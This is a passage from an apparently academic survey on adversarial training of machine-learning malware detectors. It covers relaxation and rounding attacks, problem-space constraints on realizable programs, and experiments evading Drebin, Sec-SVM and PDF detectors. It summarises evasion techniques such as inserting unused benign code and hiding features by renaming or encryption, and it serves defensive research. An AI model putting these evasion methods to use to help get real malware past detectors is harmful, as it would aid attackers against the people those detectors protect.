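In a neural network, a fractional feature usually describes neither a real program nor a random choice between real programs. In the ReLU example, u = 0.5 is not equivalent to a mixed strategy in which the evader adds the call half the time. Under that strategy, the file scores 0.5 with or without the call, so the average score is 0.5 and the detector catches the malware every time. The average file, with u = 0.5, scores −0.5. The average score equals the score of the average file for every mixed strategy only if the score is affine.

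One can relax the probabilities instead. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, give each feature its own probability distribution over the permitted values, draw the features independently, and maximize the expected loss. For binary features, let pⱼ be the probability that feature j is 1, and let F(p) be the expected payoff. With the other probabilities fixed,

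F(p) = (1 − pⱼ) F(p with pⱼ = 0) + pⱼ F(p with pⱼ = 1).

This is linear in pⱼ, so moving pⱼ to 0 or 1, whichever gives the higher payoff, never lowers the payoff. Repeating this for each feature gives a vector of 0s and 1s at least as good as the original lottery. Without a limit on edits, the maximum of F therefore equals the discrete maximum, whatever the network's architecture. In the ReLU example, the expected score is 0.5 for every p, so the false evasion disappears.

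The search is still not easy, because F is linear in each probability separately but in general neither convex nor concave in all of them together, so gradient ascent can stop at a poor solution. Xu and colleagues also need a gradient through a random draw. They get it by softening each draw, which means the features that enter the network are fractions again. Their limit on edits is approximate too, because they use a smooth penalty in place of the condition that the chance of exceeding the limit be small. Their method is faster than trying every combination of ε changed features with d values each, which takes on the order of dᵋ evaluations, because it uses a fixed number of gradient computations per file.

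Drawing each feature independently also limits the evader's mixed strategies. An evader may want to add exactly one of two calls, each with probability one half, but independent draws with those probabilities add both calls a quarter of the time and neither call another quarter. This limit does not reduce the evader's best-response payoff, since some single vector is always a best response. But an equilibrium may require a mixed strategy in which the edits are correlated.

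### Four approximate best responses

Al-Dujaili and colleagues could not find the highest-loss version of each malware sample exactly, so they tried four approximate methods, which they call inner maximizers. Each starts from the unedited malware and takes 50 steps.

Deterministic rounding begins with a search in the relaxed set. At each step, it computes how the loss changes with each feature and moves that feature by 0.02 in the direction that increases the loss, keeping all values between 0 and 1. Fifty steps are just enough to move a feature from 0 to 1. At the end, the method sets every value above a fixed threshold to 1 and every other value to 0, then restores the 1s of the original malware. It keeps the result only if the loss is higher than on the unedited file.

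Randomized rounding uses the same search but draws a separate threshold for each feature, uniformly between 0 and 1, so a feature that ends at 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3.

Bit gradient ascent keeps every feature at 0 or 1 throughout. At each step it flips every feature whose partial derivative, taken in the direction of the flip, is at least the gradient's length divided by √m, where m is the number of features. That threshold is the root-mean-square size of the partial derivatives, so the method flips features that affect the loss more than a typical one. The original 1s stay in place, but the method can remove a feature it added earlier. It returns the highest-loss vector it visited.

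Bit coordinate ascent flips one feature per step, choosing the one with the largest derivative in the direction of the flip, so it can change at most 50 features in 50 steps.

Suppose a file lacks four features, and the partial derivatives of the loss are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and −0.2. The two rounding methods raise the first three features by the same 0.02, because they use only the sign of each derivative. The root-mean-square derivative is about 0.61, so bit gradient ascent adds the first two features outright. Bit coordinate ascent adds only the first, which has the largest derivative.

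On the ReLU example, the relaxed search reaches u = 0.5 in 25 steps and stays near it. Rounding then gives 0 or 1, and the detector catches the file at either value. The two bit methods move directly between 0 and 1 and find no improvement. All four methods give the correct result that the malware cannot evade detection.

Relaxation and rounding can also fail where a real edit works. Suppose the score falls linearly from 0.5 at u = 0 to −1 at u = 0.3, then rises linearly to −0.1 at u = 1. Adding the call (u = 1) gets the malware past the detector. The relaxed search settles near u = 0.3, which deterministic rounding with a threshold of 0.5 turns into 0, so the call is left out and the attack fails. Randomized rounding adds the call in about three runs out of ten. Both bit methods add it at the first step.

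Any rounded vector that respects the constraints belongs to S, so

payoff after rounding ≤ best discrete payoff ≤ best relaxed payoff.

A failed attack therefore doesn't rule out a successful one. The upper limit would be more useful to a detector, but only the true maximum over the relaxed set provides it, and gradient ascent on a neural network may stop well below that maximum.

Finding only an approximate worst version of a file also affects training. Al-Dujaili and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst version shows how to lower the worst-case loss. If the method finds only an approximation, training may keep improving the detector on that version without improving it on a worse one.

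### The 2018 experiment

Al-Dujaili and colleagues drew 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign files from their Windows collection and kept 3,800 of each for testing. They trained one network on unedited files and four others each with one of the inner maximizers. They trained a sixth with an older method by Grosse and colleagues (2017), which adds features that raise the network's output for the benign class instead of maximizing the loss. The table gives the evasion rate of each attack against each network, in per cent.

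| Network trained on | Unedited malware | Deterministic rounding | Randomized rounding | Bit gradient ascent | Bit coordinate ascent | Grosse's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited files | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Deterministic rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Randomized rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Bit gradient ascent | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
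| Bit coordinate ascent | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Grosse's method | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

The network trained on bit coordinate ascent looks almost immune to that attack, which succeeds 7.9% of the time, barely more often than unedited malware evades detection. But randomized rounding gets 99.5% of the files past the same network. Training on randomized rounding gives the best results overall. All four inner maximizers succeed at most 7.0% of the time against the resulting network, though Grosse's attack still succeeds 35.0% of the time.

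Hardening the network by training it on randomized rounding lowered its overall accuracy only slightly, from 91.9% of test files labelled correctly to 91.3%. The hardened network missed less unedited malware than the ordinary one, but it flagged more benign files, 11.8% compared with 8.2%.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues also estimated how many different malware vectors each network was trained on. Randomized rounding produced about four times as many as ordinary training. It draws new random thresholds in each pass, so it can turn one relaxed solution into many binary vectors. Bit coordinate ascent produced no more than ordinary training, which may explain why its network learned so little. Even with randomized rounding, about four vectors per file is a tiny sample of the vectors reachable by only adding features.

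### Stability against a weak attack is not equilibrium

Training against bit coordinate ascent can stabilize once the detector has adapted to the attack. The attack then finds almost nothing new, and the loss and evasion rate barely change. This is an equilibrium only if the evader can do no better with another attack. In the table, switching to randomized rounding raises the evasion rate by 91.6 percentage points, so with the evasion rate as the payoff, the exploitability of the detector and evader pair is at least 0.916. Against the network trained on randomized rounding, switching to Grosse's attack gains 29.1 points. Both figures are lower bounds on exploitability because a better attack could gain more.

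The experiment fits a Stackelberg game more closely than a Nash game, because each attack used the finished network's own gradients. Of the six networks, the best one for the defender to commit to is the one trained on randomized rounding, because its worst evasion rate, 35.0%, is the lowest. The six attacks are a small part of the evader's choices, so 35.0% is a lower bound on the evasion rate under a true best response.

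The best network's low evasion rate against its own attack also needs some caution. *On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware* (Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues, 2018) traced the randomized-rounding attack step by step on this network. The relaxed search raised the loss, but not enough to carry the changes past the rounding threshold, so rounding set them back to zero and the attack returned the original malware. A low evasion rate can therefore mean either that no good edit exists or that rounding discarded it.

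Huang and colleagues then asked whether a detector's owner could recognize a robust network without trying other attacks. Using only the training files and the attack each network had trained on, they plotted how the loss changes under small changes to the network's parameters. The plot for the weakest hardened network, trained on bit coordinate ascent, had a small bump. The plots for the other three were smooth and gave no basis for ranking them. The weak network's plot became much more irregular once files from the other attacks were included. Such a plot may reveal a bad failure, but the clearest evidence still came from testing against attacks not used in training.

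In their 2018 paper on call sequences, Li and colleagues similarly argued that training on examples from one evasion method is not known to protect against other methods, whereas an optimal attack would set an upper limit on what weaker attacks could do. They proposed approximating the optimal attack by running gradient search from several random starting points and keeping the best result. Restarts help with local maxima in the relaxed problem, but they cannot produce a binary vector that the rounding misses.

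### Better rounding and stronger attacks since 2025

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, measured how the choice of rounding rule affects evasion rates. Using 23,196 Android apps and 10,000 binary features, they compared fixed and random thresholds with a new rule that rounds the largest changes first and stops once the detector's label flips. One of the attacks they rounded minimizes the Euclidean size of the change, which tends to spread tiny fractions over many features. These are its evasion rates under the new rule and the better of the two older ones.

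| Detector | New rounding rule | Best older rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 49.45% |
| Trained on randomized rounding | 68.36% | 26.10% |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks | 65.37% | 37.18% |
| PAD | 36.82% | 8.25% |

The detectors and the relaxed attack are the same in both columns. An evaluator using an older rule would have concluded that the ordinary network stopped half of the malware, but rounding caused every failed attack. Rounding matters less for an attack that tries to change few features, because its relaxed solutions are already close to whole numbers. That attack succeeded against the ordinary network 100% of the time with the new rule and 94.88% of the time with the next best rule.

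Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also built an attack for binary features that checks rounded candidates throughout the search instead of only at the end. Against a network trained on randomized rounding, the method that had performed best in 2018, it succeeded 51.35% of the time with at most 10 changed features, 92.01% with at most 50, and 99.45% with no limit. These rates are not directly comparable to the 2018 results because the apps and features differ. But the 99.45% rate means that training on randomized rounding had not brought this detector near an equilibrium of the feature-space game with unlimited edits. The training did give some protection under the 10-change limit, where the same attack beat the ordinary network 94.75% of the time.

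PAD looks far stronger than it is when the evader best-responds to only one of its two networks. Li and colleagues had reported accuracy above 83.45% against 27 attacks on the same collection of apps, except for attacks that imitate several benign apps. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi first attacked PAD's malware detector while ignoring its second network. Only 3.32% of files got through when any file the second network flagged counted as malicious. Once the attack took both networks into account, 94.56% did. PAD also flagged 10.43% of benign apps in this setting, compared with 3.13% for the ordinary network.

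Because these attacks change only feature vectors, the rates are evidence about the discrete feature-space game and not forecasts for real malware.

Researchers continue to train detectors this way. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes adversarial training as one of the few defences that have consistently been robust in experiments, and formulates it as the same min-max problem. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) criticize much of the earlier research for weak or unrealistic tests, and for adding a batch of edited files to the training set instead of solving the min-max problem. In experiments on Android malware, they found that training does not always need edited files that the detector misclassifies with high confidence, which suggests that a stronger inner maximizer may not always produce a better detector. In discrete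 feature spaces, robustness depended mainly on how well the features involved in training matched those involved in the attack, and less on how smooth the decision boundary was. This could help explain the 2018 table, where training on one way of choosing features often gave little protection against another.

*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) adapts adversarial training to 1,461,078 binary Android features and combines several differently trained networks. A file passes from one network to the next until one of them meets a condition for deciding. The system won the 2025 robust Android malware detection contest at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. It beat the next-best entry by up to 266% in relative terms under feature-space attacks, while flagging fewer than 1% of benign apps. The evader in that contest could query the system without limit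 and see its confidence scores, but had only limited knowledge of its design. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues suggest that the differences between the networks make the decisions unpredictable for an attacker. However, the rule that combines the networks is fixed, so the system is still a pure strategy in the game, and an evader with a copy could search for a best response to it.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares two sources of training examples for detectors that adapt as malware changes over time. The first is a gradient method that perturbs the features afresh for each small batch of files, so its examples are tailored to the current detector but may not correspond to actual programs. The second is an attack called MalGuise, which edits actual program files, but the researchers generate these examples in advance against the undefended detector, which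 training then replaces. The gradient method maximizes a loss regardless of the detection threshold, while a MalGuise file succeeds only if it scores below the threshold. The researchers therefore run MalGuise at three thresholds and train on all the files that evade detection.

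## How feature vectors fail to correspond to working programs

Rounding turns a relaxed solution into a vector of 0s and 1s, but the evader still needs a working program with that vector. *PhantomCall* (2026) notes that there may be none. Pierazzi and colleagues formalized this problem, and much of the later work uses their account.

### A feature map with no way back

Let φ map each program z to its feature vector φ(z). For software, φ usually has no inverse, because different programs can share a vector and some vectors belong to no program. *Tarallo* (2025) notes that this is true even for detectors that read API calls in sequence.

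The feature map φ also has no derivative that the evader could use. An image classifier's internal features have no inverse either, but they change smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker can follow the gradient back to the image. A malware detector's gradient shows which features to change, but the evader can't follow it back to the program, because a program either contains a call or does not. The evader therefore has to search among actual edits, either by mutating programs and learning from the resulting scores or by picking edits whose approximate effects on the features follow the gradient.

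The detector's owner chooses both the feature map φ and the classifier. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) uses a baseline map of 40 features, designed with evasion in mind, whereas EMBER, a well-known map for Windows files, has several thousand. Changing the map changes the realizable set, even if the evader can still make the same edits to the program.

### Four constraints on an edited program

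Let T be a sequence of edits that turns the malware z into T(z). The first of four constraints that Pierazzi and colleagues impose on T is that its edits must be available to the evader. Some evaders can only add code, while others can also rename or rewrite it. The second is that T(z) must preserve the malware's semantics, meaning that it passes a chosen suite of tests. A stricter suite shrinks the realizable set, so the choice of suite is part of the game's definition.

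The third constraint, plausibility, requires T(z) to look like an ordinary program to a human analyst, which is hard to check automatically. The last, robustness to preprocessing, requires that A(T(z)) equal T(z) for any step A that the defender may apply before classification, such as removing dead code. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) call this last constraint "absent artifacts" in the extended version of the same paper.

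Preprocessing could undo the simplest add-only edits. Pierazzi and colleagues object that the attack by Grosse and colleagues only adds entries to an Android app's manifest, and that a defender could detect and remove permissions the app never uses. Removing a permission the evader had added would change its feature from 1 back to 0 before the classifier computed a score.

Pierazzi and colleagues write Γ for the four constraints together and Ω for the constraints on feature vectors, such as the add-only rule. They assume that Γ determines Ω, so the vector of every program that satisfies Γ also satisfies Ω. A program whose vector satisfies Ω may still violate Γ, because some constraints, such as a condition on the program's size, may have no counterpart among the features.

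### What side effects do to the score

Suppose an evader wants to change the vector x by δ. To add one API call, it may also have to supply valid parameters and import the code that the call depends on. The finished program then has the vector

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η holds the side-effect features. These come from the requirements of a working program and not from the gradient, so they can push the score either way.

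Take the malware [1,0,0] from the earlier example, in which no working program has the second call without the third. Let the detector's score be

2x₁ − 1.2x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1,

with a positive score meaning malicious. The unedited file scores 1. An evader limited to add-only edits would like the vector [1,1,0], which scores −0.2 and passes as benign. But the working program also contains the third call, so η is [0,0,1] and the score is 0.3. The detector catches this version, and it catches the version with only the third call added, which scores 1.5.

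Pierazzi and colleagues compare the step from x + δ to x + δ + η with projection in numerical optimization, which moves a point outside the permitted set back into it. The comparison explains where η comes from, but the evader has no formula for its permitted set, and the same piece of code can have different side effects in two programs. The nearest permitted point also does not always evade detection. Suppose the evader can also rewrite the malware to reach [0,0,1]. That vector differs from [1,1,0] in all three positions, yet it scores −0.5 and evades, while both realizable vectors that differ from [1,1,0] in one position fail to evade. Finding the best feature-space vector and then repairing it therefore does not always produce a best response.

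Side effects cannot push the score below the minimum that Ω permits, because x + δ + η must also satisfy Ω. They can, however, lower the score further when an attack stops as soon as the score turns negative, since the attack stops before reaching that minimum.

Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to compute side effects exactly in advance. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, disagree for Drebin. They record the effects of the available edits in a matrix E, with one row per feature and one column per edit. An entry is +1 if the edit adds the feature, −1 if it removes it and 0 if it leaves it unchanged. If t is a binary vector marking the chosen edits, they change the original feature vector x to x + Et, corrected to keep each entry at 0 or 1 when two edits add the same feature.

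In one three-feature example, the malware is [0,1,0] and the evader may make one edit. Removing the second feature looks best because it has the larger weight, but doing so also adds the third feature, so the score doesn't change. The evader should make the other edit, which lowers the score by 0.5. For Drebin, simple string matching is enough to fill in the matrix of how each edit changes the features, because most Drebin features are names that appear in the app. Where the matrix is only approximate, Scano and colleagues apply the edits one at a time and discard those that don't help. Even with an exact matrix, the evader must still choose among combinations of edits, which can be hard when the edits affect each other.

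### What a feature-space search can prove

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a valid sequence of edits can get malware past the detector only if some vector that satisfies Ω also gets past it. The edited program's own vector meets both conditions, because Γ determines Ω and the detector labels the vector benign. It follows that if no vector in Ω evades the detector, no working program does. A defender who relies on this result has to rule out evasion for every vector in Ω, and a failed gradient search doesn't do that.

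The theorem also depends on Ω being right, but researchers often choose a simple rule such as add-only without deriving it from what evaders can do to programs. If the second weight in the example changes from −1.2 to −0.5, the four add-only vectors score 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 1, so the detector flags them all. An evader who can rewrite the malware can still reach [0,0,1], which scores −0.5. The theorem does not apply here because Γ permits a program whose vector violates Ω.

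Their sufficient condition has two parts. Some vector in Ω must evade the detector, and for every change δ that Ω permits, a valid sequence of edits must produce exactly x + δ. For binary features, Ω must therefore exclude fractions, since no edit can produce them. The second part is stronger than necessary for an evading program to exist, because one working program with an evading vector would be enough. Pierazzi and colleagues require edits for every δ because the evader may not know which edits lead to a particular vector. An evader that can change each feature separately can build any vector step by step. An image attacker can do this with pixels, but side effects usually prevent it for programs.

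If the evader can do this for only some features, the corollary guarantees that a search restricted to those features finds only vectors that correspond to programs. On Android, declared permissions are plausible candidates. Scano and colleagues point out that a new manifest entry adds no executable code, although the defender's preprocessing may still remove it. In the three-feature example with add-only edits, only the third call qualifies, because the evader can add it alone.

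Together, the corollary and the necessary condition place the evader between two limits:

best payoff on the freely editable features ≤ best realizable payoff ≤ best payoff in Ω.

An analyst can compute both ends of the interval without building a program, if the searches are exact and the assumptions hold. The interval may be wide. With the original weights, the lower end is no evasion and the upper end is evasion, so the analyst must examine the dependent calls to determine whether evasion is possible.

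### Upper bounds, lower bounds and neither

In a game, the detector's computed loss is useful only if its relation to the real loss is known. When the detector is fixed and the evader gains exactly what the detector loses and faces no penalty for editing, this relation depends on the model's errors. If the model's only error is to allow impossible vectors, the evader has every realizable choice and some extra ones, so the computed loss is an upper bound on the real loss. The computed loss is a lower bound if the model's only error is to forbid possible edits, such as deleting a call or swapping it for another, because the evader then has fewer choices than in reality. An add-only model of interdependent API calls makes both errors, so its computed loss is not guaranteed to be either bound.

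A cap on the number of changed features also excludes edits that an evader could make. Pierazzi and colleagues criticize Grosse and colleagues' limit of 20 features because the number of changed features does not directly limit a real evader. Inserting many calls that do nothing may move the vector far from its starting point with little effort.

Penalties based on distance cause a different problem. Suppose an evader can either insert fifty unused calls or rewrite one routine. The evader maximizes its chance of evasion minus the penalty for the edit, while the detector's loss is only the chance of evasion.

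| Edit | Chance of evasion | Real cost | Cost by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert fifty unused calls | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Rewrite one routine | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The real evader inserts the calls, for a payoff of 0.5 instead of the 0.4 from rewriting the routine, and the detector loses 0.6. Under the distance-based cost, the modeled evader rewrites the routine, so the computed loss is 0.9, which is too high. If the rewrite works only 30% of the time, the real evader still inserts the calls and the modeled evader still rewrites the routine, for a payoff of 0.2 instead of 0.1. The computed loss is then 0.3, which is too low. So a loss computed from the wrong costs is, in general, neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real loss. The exception is a model that multiplies every real cost by the same factor. If that factor is greater than 1, the computed loss cannot be too high.

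A penalty can also invalidate the upper bound obtained from a set that is too large. In the example with three quarters of an API call, that impossible fraction was the evader's best choice, but it harmed the detector less than the whole call did.

Recent work still uses models with all of these errors. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) describes attacks that change a malware sample's rescaled features by gradient steps, keep each feature within a fixed range of its original value, and can add a penalty for Euclidean distance. The steps can produce vectors that no program has, the range can exclude edits that a programmer could make, and the distance doesn't necessarily reflect how much work an edit takes. The resulting evasion rates are therefore neither upper nor lower bounds on what a real evader could achieve.

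*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial intrusion detection, credits Pierazzi and colleagues with explaining why success rates measured in feature space systematically overestimate those of realizable attacks. Their necessary condition supports that claim for an exact search of a set that contains every realizable vector, but not for a model that forbids deletions or limits the number of changes.

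### When a valid upper bound picks the wrong detector

Suppose a vendor has two detectors, P and Q, and a feature-space model whose only error is to allow vectors that no working program can have. The table shows each detector's loss against an evader who best-responds.

| Detector | Loss in the feature-space model | Loss against real programs |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.10 |

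The vendor minimizes the computed loss, so it commits to P, which has a computed loss of 0.30, and loses 0.25 against real malware. It would have lost 0.10 with Q. Relying on the model therefore increases its loss by 0.15, even though both computed losses are valid upper bounds.

This can happen if most of Q's weak points are at vectors that no program has, such as those with the second API call but not the third. P has fewer weak points in the model, but evaders can reach most of them. The model overstates P's loss by 0.05 and Q's by 0.40. If it had overstated both by the same amount, it would have ranked them correctly. More generally, because P has the lower computed loss, the extra loss from choosing P is at most the difference between the two overstatements, which is 0.35 here.

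Tightening the upper bound for only one detector therefore doesn't guarantee a better choice. A lower bound on Q's real loss would help more. If the vendor could show from the freely editable features that Q must lose at least 0.08, it would know that P's real loss exceeds Q's by at most 0.22. A possible difference of that size may justify building real test programs before deciding. Experiments are needed to determine whether detectors hardened in feature space withstand real edits.

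### Evasion of Drebin by working apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested whether side effects stop an evader in practice. They collected 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious Android apps from 2017 and 2018, trained two detectors on a random 66% of them, and tested on the rest. The first detector, Drebin, uses a linear SVM, here with 10,000 features. The second, Sec-SVM, is a hardened version of Drebin that limits the size of each weight, so an evader has to change more features to lower the score by the same amount.

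The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues only added code, which was taken from benign apps and never ran. Against both detectors, it produced an evading version of every malicious app it managed to edit, whether the target was a score just past the threshold or one well inside the benign range. The editing tool completed 89.5% of apps for the ordinary detector with the easier target and 73.3% for the hardened detector with the harder one. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to software bugs and leave those apps out of the success rate. A crash in the tool doesn't show whether an evading program exists, so the 100% success rate applies only to the apps the tool could handle.

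Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates how robust Sec-SVM is. Evading it took more than 50 changed features on average, which makes it the much stronger detector by that measure. But inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps, and the edited apps mostly stayed within the normal range for benign apps in size and complexity.

Hardening also reduced detection of unedited malware. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, the ordinary detector flagged 5,330 before any attack and Sec-SVM flagged 4,108. An owner who chose Sec-SVM because it forces evaders to change more features would have missed over 1,200 more unedited malicious apps, and this attack would still have evaded the detector. The comparison leaves out false alarms, and Pierazzi and colleagues attribute part of Sec-SVM's weaker performance to the way they trained it. Even so,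 the owner's choice resembles the one between P and Q, except that the owner is misled by a poor measure of how hard evasion is rather than by impossible vectors.

Pierazzi and colleagues used a weak test for preserved behaviour. They relied on the added code never running, and checked only that the edited apps installed and started on an emulator. Scano and colleagues reran the attack on 100 malicious apps for each detector. The original code produced four installable apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM, and those four failed when they ran. After one repair, the attack built every app and all of them evaded detection, but they still failed at startup. After a second repair, all 50 apps in a random sample ran. Scano and colleagues then compared each app's API calls with those of the original malware. Their table lists 32 of the 50 as passing, while their text gives 38. *REPLICANT*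 describes code taken from real apps as realizable by construction, which is hard to reconcile with these failures.

The new test also measured the extent of the side effects. The original method estimated that it would change an average of 5.0 features to evade Drebin and 13.3 to evade Sec-SVM. The edited apps actually differed in 20.7 and 26.6 features, so the estimates missed about three quarters of the changes for Drebin and half for Sec-SVM. A feature-space attack that could add or remove single features without side effects needed an average of only 1.0 change against Drebin and 6.2 against Sec-SVM. A model that penalized the evader for each changed feature would therefore give the real edits a penalty about 21 times as large as the feature-space attack's against Drebin and about 4 times as large against Sec-SVM, although the edited apps still evaded both detectors.

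Scano and colleagues' own attack gives better evidence that working malware can evade these detectors. It also evaded both detectors every time, and it changed the same number of features on average as the feature-space attack. Of 50 edited apps, 46 passed the stricter test of behaviour, and the researchers attribute the four failures to the tools that unpack and monitor the apps. Their attack can hide existing features as well as add new ones, for example by renaming a component or encrypting a web address. An add-only model excludes edits that hide features, so even an exact solution would not give an upper bound on this evader's success.

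## Whether detectors hardened in feature space resist real edits

A feature-space model that describes the evader poorly can still be useful for training. A detector trained on impossible vectors might also catch real files, just as the spam filters trained against fractional words did well on later email. Training on vectors is also much faster. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed several attacks on Windows malware detectors. Changing a feature vector by gradient steps took 0.002 seconds per example, while AIMED, which edits the files themselves, took 45.3 seconds. At those rates, generating 10,000 training examples would take 20 seconds with the gradient attack and more than five days with AIMED.

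Training a detector against feature-space attacks takes less compute than training it against real edits. To test whether it works, researchers harden a detector against a feature-space attack and then attack it with real edits. They also train a second detector on the real attack, because without that comparison a poor result could mean that the detector can't be hardened at all.

### Four PDF detectors against edited files

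*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) ran this test on four PDF malware detectors, all SVMs with curved decision boundaries. SL2013 and its successor Hidost read a document's structure, with one binary feature for each structural path. SL2013 uses 6,087 paths, while Hidost merges paths with similar meanings and uses 961. The other two, both versions of PDFRate, read metadata and content, such as file size and how often certain keywords occur. PDFRate-R has 135 real-valued features. PDFRate-B uses the same features but replaces every non-zero value with 1.

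The real attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF file. It creates random variants, keeps the most promising, and changes them again, for at most 20 rounds. A sandbox, an isolated system for running suspicious files, checks whether each variant is still malicious. EvadeML has access to the detector's scores but not its design. Because it runs a new search against each detector, it approximates a best response, though it may miss edits that would work.

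The feature-space evader starts from the vector x_M of a malicious file and looks for the vector x that minimizes

f(x) + λ‖x − x_M‖²,

where f is the detector's score. With binary features, the squared distance is the number of changed features. Tong and colleagues mostly set λ to 0.005, so 100 changes cost the evader as much as half a point of score. The search changes one randomly chosen feature at a time, in either direction, until no single change helps, and then repeats from other starting points. It needs no relaxation or rounding for the three binary detectors.

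Tong and colleagues repeatedly attacked each detector, added the vectors the attack found to the training data, and retrained the detector. For the comparison detectors, they ran EvadeML on 40 malicious files in each round. They then tested every detector by running EvadeML on 100 other malicious files. The table gives each detector's *robustness*, the percentage of those 100 files that EvadeML failed to get past it (100% minus the evasion rate).

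| Detector | Before hardening | Trained on EvadeML | Trained in feature space | Trained in feature space with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate-R | 2 | 96 | 100 | not applicable |
| PDFRate-B | 100 | not needed | 100 | 100 |

Feature-space training helped both structure-based detectors, but EvadeML still got 38 of the 100 files past SL2013 and 30 past Hidost. After training on EvadeML itself, only 4 files got past SL2013 and 2 past Hidost, so both detectors could have been made much more robust.

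The model's evader could set any binary feature to 0 or 1, so it could have chosen the vector of every file that EvadeML produced. The 38 files that beat the hardened SL2013 therefore have vectors that the model allowed but the detector still labelled benign. The distance penalty may have steered the evader away from such vectors during training, or the search may have missed them. The detector may also have learned to catch edited versions of the training files but not of other malware. Pierazzi and colleagues' guarantee for working programs applies only when no permitted vector evades the detector, and this training did not achieve that.

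For PDFRate-R, feature-space training raised robustness from 2% to 100%, compared with 96% from training on EvadeML. A difference of four files in 100 is too small to rank the two methods. PDFRate-B stopped every EvadeML file even before hardening, which surprised Tong and colleagues, so this test could not show any gain. One possible reason for its robustness is that an evader can keep raising a keyword count by adding content, but can switch the corresponding binary feature on only once.

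Feature-space training also made the detectors worse on unedited files, mainly when the owner tolerates very few false alarms. With SL2013, lowering λ from 0.05 to 0.005 gave the modelled evader more freedom, which made the detector slightly more robust to EvadeML but noticeably less accurate on unedited files.

### Fixing the features that malware needs

Tong and colleagues' remedy was to prevent the modelled evader from changing *conserved features*, which are features that a real evader cannot change in isolation without breaking the malicious function. If a PDF file attacks through a script that runs when the document opens, the structural path to that script is likely to be conserved. A feature that records whether the document names an author is not conserved, even if it separates malware from benign files well in the training data, because a malware writer can fill in a name.

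To find the conserved features, Tong and colleagues deleted one object at a time from a malicious file and ran the result in the sandbox. If the file was still malicious, they classed the object's structural path as non-conserved. They also recorded which other paths disappeared with it, since deleting an object can cut off everything below it in the tree. For each remaining path, they replaced the object with one from a benign file and tested again. A path counted as conserved for that file only if both deletion and replacement destroyed the malicious behaviour.

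Different files gave different lists, so Tong and colleagues merged them with a voting rule. They dropped a feature, along with those that depended on it, if the files where it was non-conserved outnumbered the files where it was conserved by at least three to one. This left 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for PDFRate-B. Tong and colleagues did not define conserved features for real-valued data, so they could not apply the method to PDFRate-R.

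An ordinary statistical method would not have found the same list. When Tong and colleagues used a standard penalty to reduce SL2013 to its 8 most useful features, only 3 of them were conserved. They had to keep 510 features to include all 8 conserved ones. One can learn from the training data which features distinguish malware from benign files, but not which ones malware needs.

Tong and colleagues then repeated the feature-space training but barred the evader from changing any of the original malware's conserved features. Robustness rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. The detectors also did better on unedited files than after ordinary feature-space training.

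Training against a weaker evader can produce a stronger detector, as an example with two features shows. Suppose most malware has the vector [1,1] and most benign files have [0,0], where the first feature is a script the malware needs and the second is an incidental trait. If the model lets the evader change both features, the evader moves to [0,0], which real malware cannot do because it needs the script. Retraining then adds [0,0] to the data with a malicious label, and the detector must either ignore that example or lose accuracy by flagging ordinary benign files. If the first feature is fixed, the evader can only move to [1,0]. The detector can catch that vector by relying on the script, though it will also flag some benign files that contain one.

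Robustness depends heavily on which features are fixed. Tong and colleagues also tried fixing only the conserved features that involve JavaScript, as an expert might do without running the procedure. These were the same four paths in both structure-based detectors. SL2013 reached 100% robustness, higher than with the full list, but Hidost reached only 53%, lower than with no fixed features.

A detector also cannot rely on conserved features alone. An SL2013 classifier that used only the 8 conserved features stopped every EvadeML file, but with its threshold set to flag 4% of benign files, it missed 11% of unedited malware. The constraint that conserved features stay fixed is also stricter than their definition. Changing such a feature alone breaks the malware, but an evader might change it safely together with others, for instance by moving a script to a different part of the document. A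 model that fixes the feature excludes such edits, so its loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the real loss.

### Android detectors and hidden features

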